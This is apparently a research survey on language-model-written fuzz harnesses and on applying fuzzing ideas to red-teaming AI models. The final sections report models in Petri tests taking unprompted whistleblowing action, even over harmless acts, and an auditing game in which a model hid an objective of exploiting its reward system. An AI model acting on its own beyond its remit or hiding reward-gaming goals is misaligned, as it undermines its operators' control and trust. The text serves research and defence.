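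FuzzAgent can also recognise some input-independent fuzz blockers. In the compression library zlib, one harness called the main function, `deflate`, but never supplied the optional file header, so the code that writes the header never ran. FuzzAgent traced the unexecuted branch to a missing call to `deflateSetHeader` and wrote a new harness that called it at the right point. Removing the agent that analyses coverage reduced total coverage by 18.5%.

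FuzzAgent covered 45.1% more branches than the existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses across the 20 libraries. The exception was OpenSSL, for which people have written well over a hundred fuzzers. Those fuzzers covered 35,983 branches, about twice as many as FuzzAgent did.

Lyu and colleagues also checked by hand every crash that FuzzAgent and three other generators had classified as a library bug:

| Generator | Crashes classified as library bugs | Genuine |
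|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 |

One of PromeFuzz's errors shows why these crashes are hard to judge. In its harness for libaom, a video library, one byte of the input selects the image format, either I420 or I444. I420 stores colour at reduced resolution, so each of its two colour planes needs only a quarter as much memory as the brightness plane. In I444, all three planes are the same size. The harness always allocates memory for I420, so if the input selects I444, libaom reads past the end of the colour planes. This happens several calls deep in libaom's encoder, and the sanitizer's report looks like a serious flaw in libaom. The harness also breaks no rule in the encoding function's description, because the memory layout is documented elsewhere.

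FuzzAgent inspects the objects in a debugger at the moment of the crash and uses their values to look for the relevant rule. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs it found. It found 21 bugs in libaom, including two that an attacker could combine to run code on another computer.

Figures for the same tool vary widely between papers. PromeFuzz's precision was 0.3% in this experiment and 42.9% in SynapseFlow's. Part of the difference comes from what each study counted as a genuine bug. SynapseFlow counted 21 for PromeFuzz, all in deprecated functions or functions that rely on the caller for valid arguments. The two studies also used different models and projects.

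Chance also affects how much coverage a tool achieves. Lyu and colleagues generated harnesses five times for each library and fuzzed each set five times. FuzzAgent's coverage varied by about 10% between sets of harnesses but only 1.3% between fuzzing runs with the same set. A comparison that generates harnesses only once, as earlier studies did, can therefore rank the tools wrongly.

### Matching human-written harnesses

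QuartetFuzz found faults in existing harnesses by applying the principles for a correct harness, and it also generates new harnesses. One agent selects a feature of the library and its entry points. A second collects the rules for using them and cites a file and line number for each. A third writes the harness and tries to break it with inputs chosen to expose likely mistakes.

Sheng and colleagues compared its output with 100 human-written harnesses from 39 projects. Each generator received the project and the name of the function to test. A stub replaced the human harness, so the model couldn't copy it. Every harness then had ten runs of ten minutes from an empty corpus:

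| | Human | QuartetFuzz | PromeFuzz | OSS-Fuzz-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average line coverage | 17.7% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Harnesses that built and covered some code | 100 | 96 | 74 | 64 |

An ordinary significance test can't show that two harness authors are equally good, because a small experiment may simply miss a difference. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test. If d is the true average difference in coverage, the test tries to reject two hypotheses:

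d ≤ −2 percentage points and d ≥ +2 percentage points.

Rejecting both hypotheses means d lies between −2 and +2. The observed difference was 0.03 points for lines and −0.07 for branches, and the test decisively rejected both hypotheses.

This result holds on average, but line coverage differed by more than two points in 28 of the 100 cases, with QuartetFuzz ahead in 17 and the human harness in 11. In some cases, QuartetFuzz gained coverage by letting the input choose the library's options. In others, the human harness was ahead because its author had covered more of the library's functions.

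The choice of cases limits the conclusion. Three researchers selected harnesses that built cleanly, ran for ten minutes without crashing, and had shown stable coverage in OSS-Fuzz. They excluded any harness in which their audit had found a fault. The generator therefore had to match good human work, but on projects that were relatively easy to build. Even so, four of its gains came from setup calls that were missing from human harnesses that had passed the audit. The human harnesses are also public, so the model may have seen them in training. SynapseFlow's evaluation included 11 libraries that related studies had never used, partly to reduce this risk.

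Coverage is also only a proxy for finding bugs, and a ten-minute run that starts from an empty file mainly tests the first layers of a parser. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that coverage doesn't show whether a harness is correct, and point to their results on real projects as further evidence.

The 115 harnesses that QuartetFuzz generated for 23 projects produced 81 crashes. QuartetFuzz attributed 44 of these to faults in its own harnesses, which it then repaired. The researchers reported the other 37, plus five found later with better seeds. Of these 42 reports, maintainers have fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected two, and 11 await review. The published false-positive rate of 4.8% counts the 11 unreviewed reports as genuine. Among the 31 that maintainers have answered, the rate is 6.5%, still far below that of most earlier generators.

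### Seeds, input generators and system-call descriptions

Models can also supply the fuzzer's inputs, as in the SeedAIchemy experiments, where a model wrote search terms for sample files. FuzzAgent's agents find their own seeds and dictionaries by searching related projects. In five-hour runs with the same harnesses, their seeds increased coverage by 19.9% over an empty corpus, while those from OSS-Fuzz increased it by 16.9%. The agents' dictionary increased coverage by 11.8%, while the one from OSS-Fuzz slightly reduced it.

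Language models write text, but 73% of the programs in Google's FuzzBench benchmark accept only binary formats such as images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* that an image-generating model would be far too slow for fuzzing, since a million images at ten seconds each would take 115 days. Such models also support few file formats.

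G2Fuzz prompts a language model to write Python programs that generate input files. A script of a few lines can use an existing image library to write a TIFF with LZW compression, a feature that several earlier format-aware fuzzers couldn't produce. AFL++ then mutates the files at its usual speed. When AFL++ stops reaching new code, G2Fuzz prompts the model for generators that add new features of the format.

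Dividing the work this way keeps the model's cost below $0.20 for 24 hours of fuzzing. Writing a description of the MP4 video format by hand for FormatFuzzer, an older tool, could take more than a week. G2Fuzz covered more code and found more bugs than AFL++ on most programs in three benchmarks, and found ten new bugs in current software.

For network protocols, the tool ChatAFL uses a model to extract the message grammar from the published standard. According to Yu and colleagues, it also adds messages to the seeds and suggests new ones when coverage stalls.

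System-call descriptions for syzkaller are harder for a language model to write, because the necessary facts are scattered through the kernel's source code. KernelGPT (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) gives a model the code that handles a driver's calls and prompts it to identify any other code required. It retrieves that code and repeats the prompt. It then checks the finished description with existing validation tools and returns any errors to the model.

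The Linux device mapper, which combines physical disks into virtual ones, illustrates the advantage of a language model over fixed rules. SyzDescribe, an older rule-based tool, normally reads a device's name from the field `name`, but this driver also sets a rarely used field, `nodename`, which takes precedence. SyzDescribe therefore looked for the device at the wrong path. It also recorded the wrong number for the command that lists devices. A program sends 3,241,737,474, but the driver looks up the command using only the last byte, which is 2, and SyzDescribe recorded 2 as the number to send. KernelGPT got both the path and the number right, and fuzzing with its description found three new bugs in this driver.

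KernelGPT's descriptions exposed 24 previously unknown bugs in Linux, and developers have fixed 12 of them. The syzkaller developers asked for some of the descriptions and added them to the project.

### Finding flaws by reading the code

A model that reads code closely enough to write a harness may also find a flaw in it. QuartetFuzz did this while preparing a harness for ICU, a widely used library for international text. The agent that collects usage rules was examining `createFromRules`, which builds an object for converting text from one script to another. It recorded that the code for destroying a rule object frees five pointers. If an error stops construction early, some of these pointers have never been set, so the cleanup code frees whatever addresses they happen to contain. This report helped the next agent write a harness that triggered the flaw, which ICU's developers have since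 fixed.

Reading the code suggested where to look, and fuzzing produced an input that proved the flaw was real. In the FlexBuffers case, the fuzzer first found a crash, and an agent then read the callers to decide whether the crash mattered. Models can also find flaws outside a fuzzing pipeline. When Google announced the 26 vulnerabilities, it mentioned separate work in which AI had found an exploitable memory flaw in the database SQLite.

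### How maintainers respond

Before deploying QuartetFuzz, Sheng and colleagues contacted the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects to propose working together on generated harnesses and bug reports. More than half (58%) never replied. The others ranged from receptive (24%) to refusing outright (10%). Their main concern was trust, because earlier automated tools had sent them many reports with convincing sanitizer output for faults that turned out to be in the harness.

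Maintainers seem to deal with reports faster when there is a prior relationship. Projects that had agreed to collaborate, or that the sponsor had asked the researchers to test, received 24 of the 42 reports and have answered them all. The other projects received 18 and have left 11 unanswered. Both groups had similar numbers of reports per project, so the researchers attribute the difference mostly to delays by maintainers.

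Some maintainers adopted new harnesses or tests as well as bug fixes. OpenSSL's maintainers adopted a rewritten harness that reached 2.64 times as many branches as the old one. The maintainers of PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, turned the crashing inputs into permanent tests.

### Expert advice as instructions for agents

Security companies have begun to publish their knowledge in a form that agents can use directly. One example is the harness-writing guide from Trail of Bits, a "skill" that users can install in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The guide explains when to write a new harness and when to rely on an existing one, recommends starting with parsers, and gives a reason for each rule. A troubleshooting table links symptoms to likely causes. If the fuzzer finds no crashes, for example, the agent should check whether the fuzzer is reaching the relevant code.

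To test how much written instructions help, Sheng and colleagues gave five models the QuartetFuzz checklist and access to the source code, but not the rest of the system. The best result was 79 working harnesses out of 100, compared with 96 for the full system. Each model produced 6 to 14 more working harnesses when it could compile, run and revise them. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the instructions the same and removed only the step in which QuartetFuzz attacks its own harness. Twelve more harnesses then failed. All twelve compiled and ran but never reached the code they were supposed to test, a mistake that the missing step would have exposed.

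### What people still decide

Several of the remaining errors should become rarer as models improve. FuzzAgent's experiments used DeepSeek V3.2. When Lyu and colleagues replaced it with the newer GLM-5.2, coverage rose by 18%. They also gave the new model 20 false positives that the old one had accepted, and it rejected 14 of them.

Other errors depend on information that isn't in the code. Maintainers rejected six of FuzzAgent's reports that had passed the researchers' review. In one, a small file made the video library libvpx run out of memory. The maintainers closed the report because the format allows images of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, so they expect such memory use. They had not written this down anywhere the agent could find it. Two other reports described real failures that the maintainers considered out of scope for the current release. Lyu and colleagues suggest recording such decisions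 for the agents to consult, and until then they check every report manually before sending it.

People also decide which callers to trust. This decision determines whether the FlexBuffers crash is a bug, and whether SynapseFlow found 31 bugs or 7. Sheng and colleagues build one such decision into QuartetFuzz, which favors public functions as entry points. Their reason is that a model new to the project lacks the developers' authority to call internal functions.

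All of these evaluations count crashes and sanitizer errors. A model could draft an assertion to detect other faults, such as a wrong tax calculation, but someone has to know the correct result.

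## Does fuzzing replace understanding or aim a search with it?

Harnesses, seeds and grammars all give a fuzzer information about its target, whether a person or a language model writes them. People who use fuzzers disagree about how much of the result comes from that information and how much comes from the search.

### Two positions

On one view, fuzzing is valuable because it finds flaws nobody foresaw in code that the people running the fuzzer have never read. In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) ran an existing fuzzer on around 5,000 Ubuntu programs, more than anyone could have studied first, and detected 4,908 bugs. The scheduler they built decides how long to fuzz each program based on the progress so far, without needing to know what the program does.

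The search can also reach inputs unlike those its user supplied. The magazine ;login: (2016) printed a developer's account of running AFL on his own code, starting from a key file in the PKCS #15 format. AFL gradually turned this file into a valid keyring for the encryption program PGP, which uses an entirely different format. The developer was surprised to find himself stepping through his keyring code.

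*Challenges of guided fuzzing*, part of AFL's own documentation, says fuzzing had found the vast majority of the flaws that let attackers run their own code or gain extra privileges in security-critical software. But it also calls fuzzing "relatively shallow", because random changes are very unlikely to reach some parts of a program.

The opposing view is that people's knowledge of the target determines what the fuzzer finds. A single valid sample file got AFLFast past readelf's first checks, and changes to libpng's harness let the fuzzer reach code that years of fuzzing had missed.

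Experts' working habits also support this view. In *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections*, Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury summarise a September 2019 meeting of researchers and practitioners in Japan. They write that many researchers think people are involved only before and after a run, whereas security auditors go back and forth between the code and the fuzzer. Ned Williamson, a security researcher at Google, demonstrated this at the meeting. He reads the code to find a unit that may contain a flaw, fuzzes that unit, and patches out whatever blocks the fuzzer. If the fuzzer spends its time on irrelevant code, he adjusts the harness. Once he has a potential vulnerability, he puts the obstacles back one by one and adapts the input until it passes them all.

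In a follow-up survey of 24 experts, 71% named better automation among the most important challenges. Practitioners were noticeably more interested than academics in involving people while the fuzzer runs. The experts answered before language models could write usable harnesses, so the survey can't show how they would divide the work today.

### Reaching, triggering and noticing a flaw

A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. It is only an illustration, not an established model. For any one flaw, the chance that a single run finds it is

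P(find) = P(reach) × P(trigger | reach) × P(notice | trigger).

The run must reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, and fail in a way the fuzzer can recognise. The probabilities change as the corpus grows, so the formula describes one moment in a fuzzing campaign.

People's contributions affect different factors:

- **Harness:** mainly P(reach), because it determines which functions run. Its fixed arguments and settings can also make a flaw impossible to trigger.
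- **Seeds and grammars:** mainly P(reach), because they get inputs past the parser. A seed that is already close to an attack also raises P(trigger), as in the libwebp experiment.
- **Annotations:** mainly P(trigger), because they reward progress that edge coverage misses. In a maze, they also help the fuzzer reach new code.
- **Oracle:** P(notice).

The Magma benchmark records separately whether a fuzzer reaches a flaw and whether it triggers it. In *AIJon*, Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran AFL++ on Magma's 138 flaws for 24 hours, ten times per target. AFL++ reached just over half of the flaws (72) and triggered just over half of those (38). Magma checks the triggering condition directly, so it counts a triggered flaw even if the program doesn't crash. In ordinary fuzzing, some of the 38 might have gone unnoticed.

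Suppose a parser rejects any file with a wrong 32-bit checksum. One in 1,000 accepted files triggers an overflow in the code after this check. One overflow in ten crashes the program, and the rest do no visible damage. The fuzzer completes 1,000 runs a second on each machine.

| Setup | Reach | Trigger | Notice | Average time to find the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1/2³² | 1/1,000 | 1/10 | 1,360 years |
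| 1,000 machines | 1/2³² | 1/1,000 | 1/10 | 16 months |
| One machine, with a mutator that repairs the checksum | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | 1/10 | 100 seconds |
| The same, with a sanitizer | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | 1 | 10 seconds |

The example assumes that nine in ten repaired files are still invalid for another reason, and it ignores the time a sanitizer adds to each run. Even so, a few lines of code that repair the checksum help far more than a thousandfold increase in computing. If the harness never calls the parser, P(reach) is zero, so even 1,000 machines will never find the flaw.

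These numbers were chosen to favour knowledge. If one run in a million exposed the flaw, a single machine would find it in about 17 minutes on average, and there would be little point in studying the code first.

### The exponential cost of new flaws

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, investigated how much additional computing achieves. They used a model that Böhme had presented in *STADS* (2018), which treats fuzzing like the collection of species in ecology. Each input is a sample, and each flaw is a species that the fuzzer discovers when it first samples it. (The model works the same way for branches or other things worth counting.) If a random input exposes flaw i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

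S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Here, pᵢ corresponds to P(find) in the formula above. Using m times as many machines replaces n with m × n.

For a single rare flaw, doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance of discovery, until that chance reaches about 63%. The total number of flaws found grows much more slowly because some flaws are far rarer than others. One of Böhme and Falk's simulations has 1,000 species, and the chance of finding each on one machine lies between 1 and 1 in 2³², spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of the machines brings species up to twice as rare within range, which adds about 31 species (1,000/32). Going from 1,024 machines to 2,048 therefore adds about as many species as going from one to two.

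As a result, finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Böhme and Falk illustrate this with an imaginary case in which Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs. Google switches to 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. To find another five in a month with the same setup, an attacker would need about 250 million machines.

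Finding the same flaws faster takes far fewer extra machines, because doubling the number of machines halves the time. Based on the researchers' data, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

The data come from more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs. libFuzzer ran on 263 OSS-Fuzz programs and on 25 programs from a Google test suite that each contain a known vulnerability. AFL ran on six other open-source programs. When the number of known vulnerabilities found was plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines, a straight line explained more than 97% of the variation. In the AFL experiments, such a line also fitted the number of new seeds well for three programs, while the other three gained even less from each doubling of machines.

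The experiments have several limits:

- Böhme and Falk didn't use different numbers of machines. They took the records of ordinary runs and divided the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if every machine instantly shared its discoveries with the others. In a small additional test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share their inputs scaled little better than fuzzers without feedback.
- They removed the seed corpora from the OSS-Fuzz programs, so the curves for these programs describe a search that starts from almost nothing.
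- The formula assumes fixed probabilities, which fits fuzzing without feedback. A coverage-guided fuzzer raises some of them as its corpus grows. For such fuzzers, the evidence is the measured curves, and the model only suggests an explanation.
- The result depends on how rare the flaws are. It wouldn't hold if all flaws were equally likely or if only one were left.

*UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated parallel fuzzing can speed up by a larger factor than the increase in machines, and suggests that this may threaten the law. Such a speed-up would mainly affect the claim about finding the same flaws faster. It would overturn the claim that new flaws require exponentially more machines only if the advantage kept growing as machines were added.

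Real projects also don't follow a smooth curve. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found that discoveries often come in short bursts after long quiet periods. Changes in the software cause some of this, and Google's system accentuates it by giving more computing resources to harnesses that are still reaching new code. In Böhme and Falk's own data, coverage of the XML library libxml2 rose in two separate phases, so coverage can rise again after a plateau.

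### What knowledge is worth in machines

The model also gives an exchange rate between knowledge and computing. As long as m × p is small,

(1 − p)^(m × n) ≈ (1 − m × p)ⁿ.

The left side is the chance of missing a flaw with m times as many inputs, and the right side is the chance of missing it when each input is m times as likely to expose it. A change that makes each run m times as likely to expose every remaining flaw therefore has the same effect as using m times as many machines. In the checksum example, the mutator raises P(reach) by a factor of about 430 million, so matching it would take about 430 million times as many machines.

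Each new flaw takes more computing to find than the last, so a given insight saves more computing as a campaign goes on. Early in a campaign, bugs take little computing to find, and there may be nothing to gain from reading the code. One practitioner quoted by Böhme and Falk concluded that "fuzzing everything a little" is a good way to find easy bugs. Nikolić and Jain's scheduler in effect does this, which helps explain how they could find thousands of bugs without studying the programs. Insight saves more on a library that has been in OSS-Fuzz for years, where new bugs take much more computing to find. Cornelius Aschermann, who worked on REDQUEEN and NAUTILUS, told Böhme and Falk that better mutations and feedback can cut the computing needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude, and gave grammars as an example.

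A theoretical paper, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), reaches a similar conclusion by comparing imagined scenarios. In these scenarios, more "creative" searches find more vulnerabilities than faster ones, even if each attempt takes longer. Better general-purpose fuzzers could also raise the chance of finding vulnerabilities without knowledge of the target. However, Schiller writes in *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing* (2026) that practical progress appears to have stalled despite many new tools.

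The exchange rate holds only if an insight helps with some flaws without making others harder to find. Vadayath and colleagues showed that this condition can fail. They annotated the functions that contain Magma's flaws, so the fuzzer had much better guidance than an analyst could normally give it. It triggered 34 flaws with a language model's annotations and 37 with people's annotations, while plain AFL++ triggered 38. The model's annotations sped up the fuzzer on 16 flaws and slowed it down on 18.

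The annotations diverted the fuzzer's effort. In libxml2, AFL++ reached one flaw almost 7 million times, but the version with human annotations reached it only about 400,000 times because it was concentrating on another flaw. In libtiff, the annotated fuzzer triggered a flaw after reaching it 4 million times, then returned to the same code another 60 million times. Some annotations were also uninformative. One tracked a variable that had the same value in 2,978 of the 2,995 saved inputs that reached it. Annotating one SQLite flaw at a time gave mixed results, so competition between annotations can't fully explain the results.

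### Five kinds of understanding

"Understanding the program" can mean several things, and fuzzing depends on some much more than others.

| Understanding of | Example | Does fuzzing need it? |
|---|---|---|
| the interface | libpng processes unknown chunks only if the caller registers them | Yes, for a library. AFL can often run a finished program without it. |
| the input format | a JPEG file starts with certain bytes | Partly. Sample files can replace written rules, and coverage feedback can discover simple ones. |
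| the implementation | which condition blocks the code behind it | Not at first, but often when the fuzzer stalls. |
| likely mistakes | programmers often store a large count in too small a field | Usually not, but it helps people choose where to fuzz. |
| correct behaviour | the right amount of tax | Not for crashes and memory errors. Otherwise, yes. |

Fuzzing saves the most work by removing the need to predict the particular flaw. An analyst can write a good harness without knowing which line is wrong, and a sanitizer detects an out-of-bounds write whatever mistake caused it. The first view is right that fuzzing replaces this part of understanding, but the fuzzer may still need help to reach the faulty line.

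Knowledge of likely mistakes matters when coverage can't guide the fuzzer to the input that triggers a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in FFmpeg's H.264 video decoder. H.264 divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg counts them with a 32-bit number but records them in a table with 16-bit entries, where 65,535 means "no slice". In a frame with 65,536 slices, the last slice therefore has the same number as an empty entry, and FFmpeg writes outside its allocated memory. Ordinary frames have only a few slices, and edge coverage gives the fuzzer almost no reward for getting from a few hundred to 65,536. The flaw was 16 years old when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic language model, found it by examining the code.

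*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) used past mistakes more systematically. Its system, AFuzz, gives language-model agents a report of an old bug and has them look for the same kind of error elsewhere. One report described how Maglev, a compiler inside Google's JavaScript engine V8, truncated the number of inputs to an operation to 16 bits. The agents found the same error in Turboshaft, another part of V8. To trigger it, they wrote a WebAssembly program with two jump tables of 33,000 entries each, which together exceed the 16-bit limit of 65,535. The test for the original bug was a JavaScript function with a very large number of local variables. A fuzzer could have mutated that function indefinitely without producing the WebAssembly program.

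Search is least able to replace an understanding of correct behaviour, because a wrong answer looks like any other output. Böhme and colleagues list detecting flaws that don't cause crashes, such as information leaks and privilege escalation, among the open problems of fuzzing. Comparing two implementations avoids having to specify the correct answer, but it requires a second implementation without the same error.

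### Is automation absorbing the human part?

One objection to the second view is that each task that supposedly required human understanding has later become partly automatic. Fuzzers can now solve simple comparisons, and language models write harnesses that match good human ones in average coverage. Vadayath and colleagues found that a model's annotations helped a fuzzer through levels of Super Mario Bros. about as quickly as IJON's original annotations. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), which combines a language model's analysis of the code with coverage-guided fuzzing, found 36 of 40 flaws in a benchmark and 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real projects. At Anthropic, engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws overnight and had a working attack the next morning. If this continues, better tools may make human knowledge unnecessary.

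Defenders of the second view can reply that the understanding has moved into the tool or the model, which is true of some kinds of automation but not others. A sanitizer or Fuzzilli's model of JavaScript contains knowledge that people wrote down once and every user can reuse. But a fuzzer that copies a value from a comparison into its input has no information about what the value means, because a measurement that takes little compute has made that understanding unnecessary.

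Language models gather new information about each target. In Carlini and colleagues' setup, the model first ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. It then reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a flaw and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code where needed. This is very similar to Williamson's method. The model now supplies the understanding that a human expert would otherwise provide, and the yield still depends on that understanding.

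Researchers can test the claim that fuzzing uses understanding to aim a search, instead of treating every success as proof of hidden understanding. They remove information about the target and measure what happens. A fuzzer for programming languages reaches much less code without its grammar, and language models produce fewer working harnesses without example calls. These experiments support the claim that the search needs information about the target, but not the stronger claim that a person has to supply it.

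People still supply some of the understanding indirectly. AFuzz drew on a collection of 3,146 past bug reports. Its agents worked through about 750 of them in a month and found 40 bugs in V8, three of them duplicates. Park and Yun also write that designing the agents' tasks took expertise and repeated experiments. However, a single agent that divided up the work itself performed about as well as their four-stage design, so people may not always need to design the tasks. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* credits Mythos Preview with another FFmpeg flaw, an overflow that AddressSanitizer detected when a fuzzed input was run through one of FFmpeg's fuzzing harnesses.

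Yu and colleagues expect people and models to work together, partly because models make things up and can't be held accountable. Fabrication is already a small problem for memory errors, since a sanitizer can confirm or refute the model's hypothesis. Carlini and colleagues report no false positives in FFmpeg for this reason. Judging whether a real defect matters is harder to automate, though models are getting better at it. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. For curl, however, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that five findings yielded only one vulnerability.

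## What this suggests for combining interpretability with red-teaming

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Red-teaming is a search for inputs or situations that make an AI model behave badly. If partly understanding a program helps people direct a fuzzer, partial knowledge of a network's internals might help a red team decide where to search, even though nobody can yet fully explain a large model. Researchers have begun to test this by planting flaws in models and measuring which tools help investigators find them.

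### Petri and its seed instructions

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is probably the closest thing to a fuzzer for a language model's behaviour. A person writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph in ordinary language describing a situation to try. An auditor model uses this to invent a user, write the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), simulate tools such as an email account, and talk to the target model. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back several turns and try something else. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript.

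The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over Petri's development so that the results would be independent of any AI company. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how people write the seeds. The writers spend most of their time collecting ideas for behaviours and scenarios, including some that may only matter for more capable models. They try rough drafts on a few models, including older ones that misbehave more readily, and read the transcripts. When a seed leaves out background, the auditor often fills the gap with something implausible, so the writers add names, places and other concrete details.

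Small changes to a scenario can change the result considerably. In one experiment, Anthropic gave models routine tasks at fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Whether the models tried to report it depended heavily on how much freedom the system prompt gave them. GPT-5's whistleblowing score fell from about 0.25 to less than 0.05 when the prompt no longer encouraged independent action. Some models also tried to report harmless acts, such as a company putting sugar in candy.

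The average scores also depend on which seeds the set contains. If 10 of 100 seeds give a model an opportunity to deceive someone and it does so in five, its deception rate is 5%. Adding 100 seeds without such an opportunity halves the rate, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds.

### How the parts correspond

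| Fuzzing | Red-teaming a model | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Simulated environment, including the system prompt and tools | Good. Both determine what the target can do, and an unrealistic one can produce false findings. |
| Seed corpus | Seed instructions | Fairly good. People choose the starting points, but an auditor model interprets them instead of mutating them. |
| Input grammar | List of behaviours to look for | Poor. A grammar describes inputs, while the list describes outcomes. |
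| Code coverage | Internal features that the tests activate | Poor so far. Activating more of a network doesn't reliably expose more faults. |
| Fuzz blocker | Anything that keeps a behaviour from appearing, such as suspicion of a test | Good, but the cause is harder to locate. |
| Sanitizer | Judge model | Poor. A sanitizer applies a fixed rule, while a judge has to interpret a conversation. |

Input grammars have no real counterpart here, because a language model accepts any text and there is no parser to get past. The difficulty is in writing a plausible situation that could also prompt the behaviour. A list of behaviours helps people notice what their seeds leave out, but it can't generate tests by itself.

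Seeds may matter more in red-teaming than in fuzzing. AFL could build a JPEG from the word "hello" because coverage feedback let it keep and build on each input that reached new code. Petri's auditor adapts within a conversation, but the standard process runs the seeds separately and scores each transcript only at the end. Partial progress towards a behaviour doesn't carry over from one conversation to the next, so the process may miss the behaviour if no seed comes near it.

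### Neuron coverage

A neural network executes nearly the same code for every input, so ordinary code coverage reveals little about how well a set of inputs has tested it. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. Its measure, neuron coverage, scales each neuron's output to between 0 and 1 and counts the neurons that exceed a chosen threshold t on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons with output above t on at least one test) / (all neurons).

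DeepXplore altered images to raise this number and kept those on which similarly trained networks disagreed, so a second network served as the oracle. Ordinary test sets seemed to leave much of a network unexplored by this measure. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *TensorFuzz* (2018) then applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, which its authors believed nobody had done before.

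Later experiments cast doubt on the idea. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard methods for generating misleading images so that they also raised neuron coverage, then generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. If neuron coverage worked like code coverage in fuzzing, suites with higher coverage should have exposed more errors. Coverage and errors exposed had a strong positive correlation in only two of 64 comparisons and a negative one in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

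*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the earlier methods probably found errors because they already searched for inputs that would mislead the network, not because they measured coverage. A branch in a program also usually separates cases that the programmer meant to handle differently, whereas a neuron crossing a threshold need not mark any such distinction, and the threshold is arbitrary. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, the same activity gives 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

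More elaborate measures have problems of their own. One of them, called Neural Coverage, does without thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, illustrate the difficulty with a single neuron. Two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, which have a variance of

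(10² + 10²) / 2 = 100.

Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to

(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 62.5.

Coverage has gone down although the larger suite includes all the original tests. The measure's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower coverage. But then the result depends on test order. Starting with +5 and −5 gives 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the measure by up to 10.42%.

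In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage measures on language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage only 0.32% more than inputs with mere noise, so the measures responded mainly to novelty. Using coverage to guide the search increased the number of inputs that caused errors by less than 5%. The measures were more useful for checking whether a test suite was varied.

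A narrower measure may do better. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of harmful requests to identify patterns of internal activity related to safety, then measures coverage of those patterns alone. This measure distinguished useful safety tests from redundant or harmless ones, while the neuron-level measures did not. However, someone has to choose the initial requests, and the measure may miss a kind of harm that nobody included. IJON annotations have a similar limit, since they reward only the kinds of progress an analyst thought to annotate.

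### Finding planted flaws

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether interpretability could help people find flaws in an image classifier. The researchers planted 12 trojans, each making a particular feature trigger a wrong label. For example, the network often labelled photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

The researchers then applied nine tools that construct images to trigger a chosen label. Groups of 100 people used these images to try to pick the real trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single tool led to more than 50% correct answers. The group that saw the images from all the tools did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Images based on individual neurons inside the network were less helpful than images based on the output for the wrong label.

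The setup favoured the tools because they already had the wrong label as a target. A red team looking for unknown flaws would have to find both the trigger and the mistake. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an existing image that influenced the network. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, even on images that contained the trigger.

Researchers have run auditing games on language models, in which one team plants a behaviour and another tries to identify it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system, and three of four human teams found the objective.

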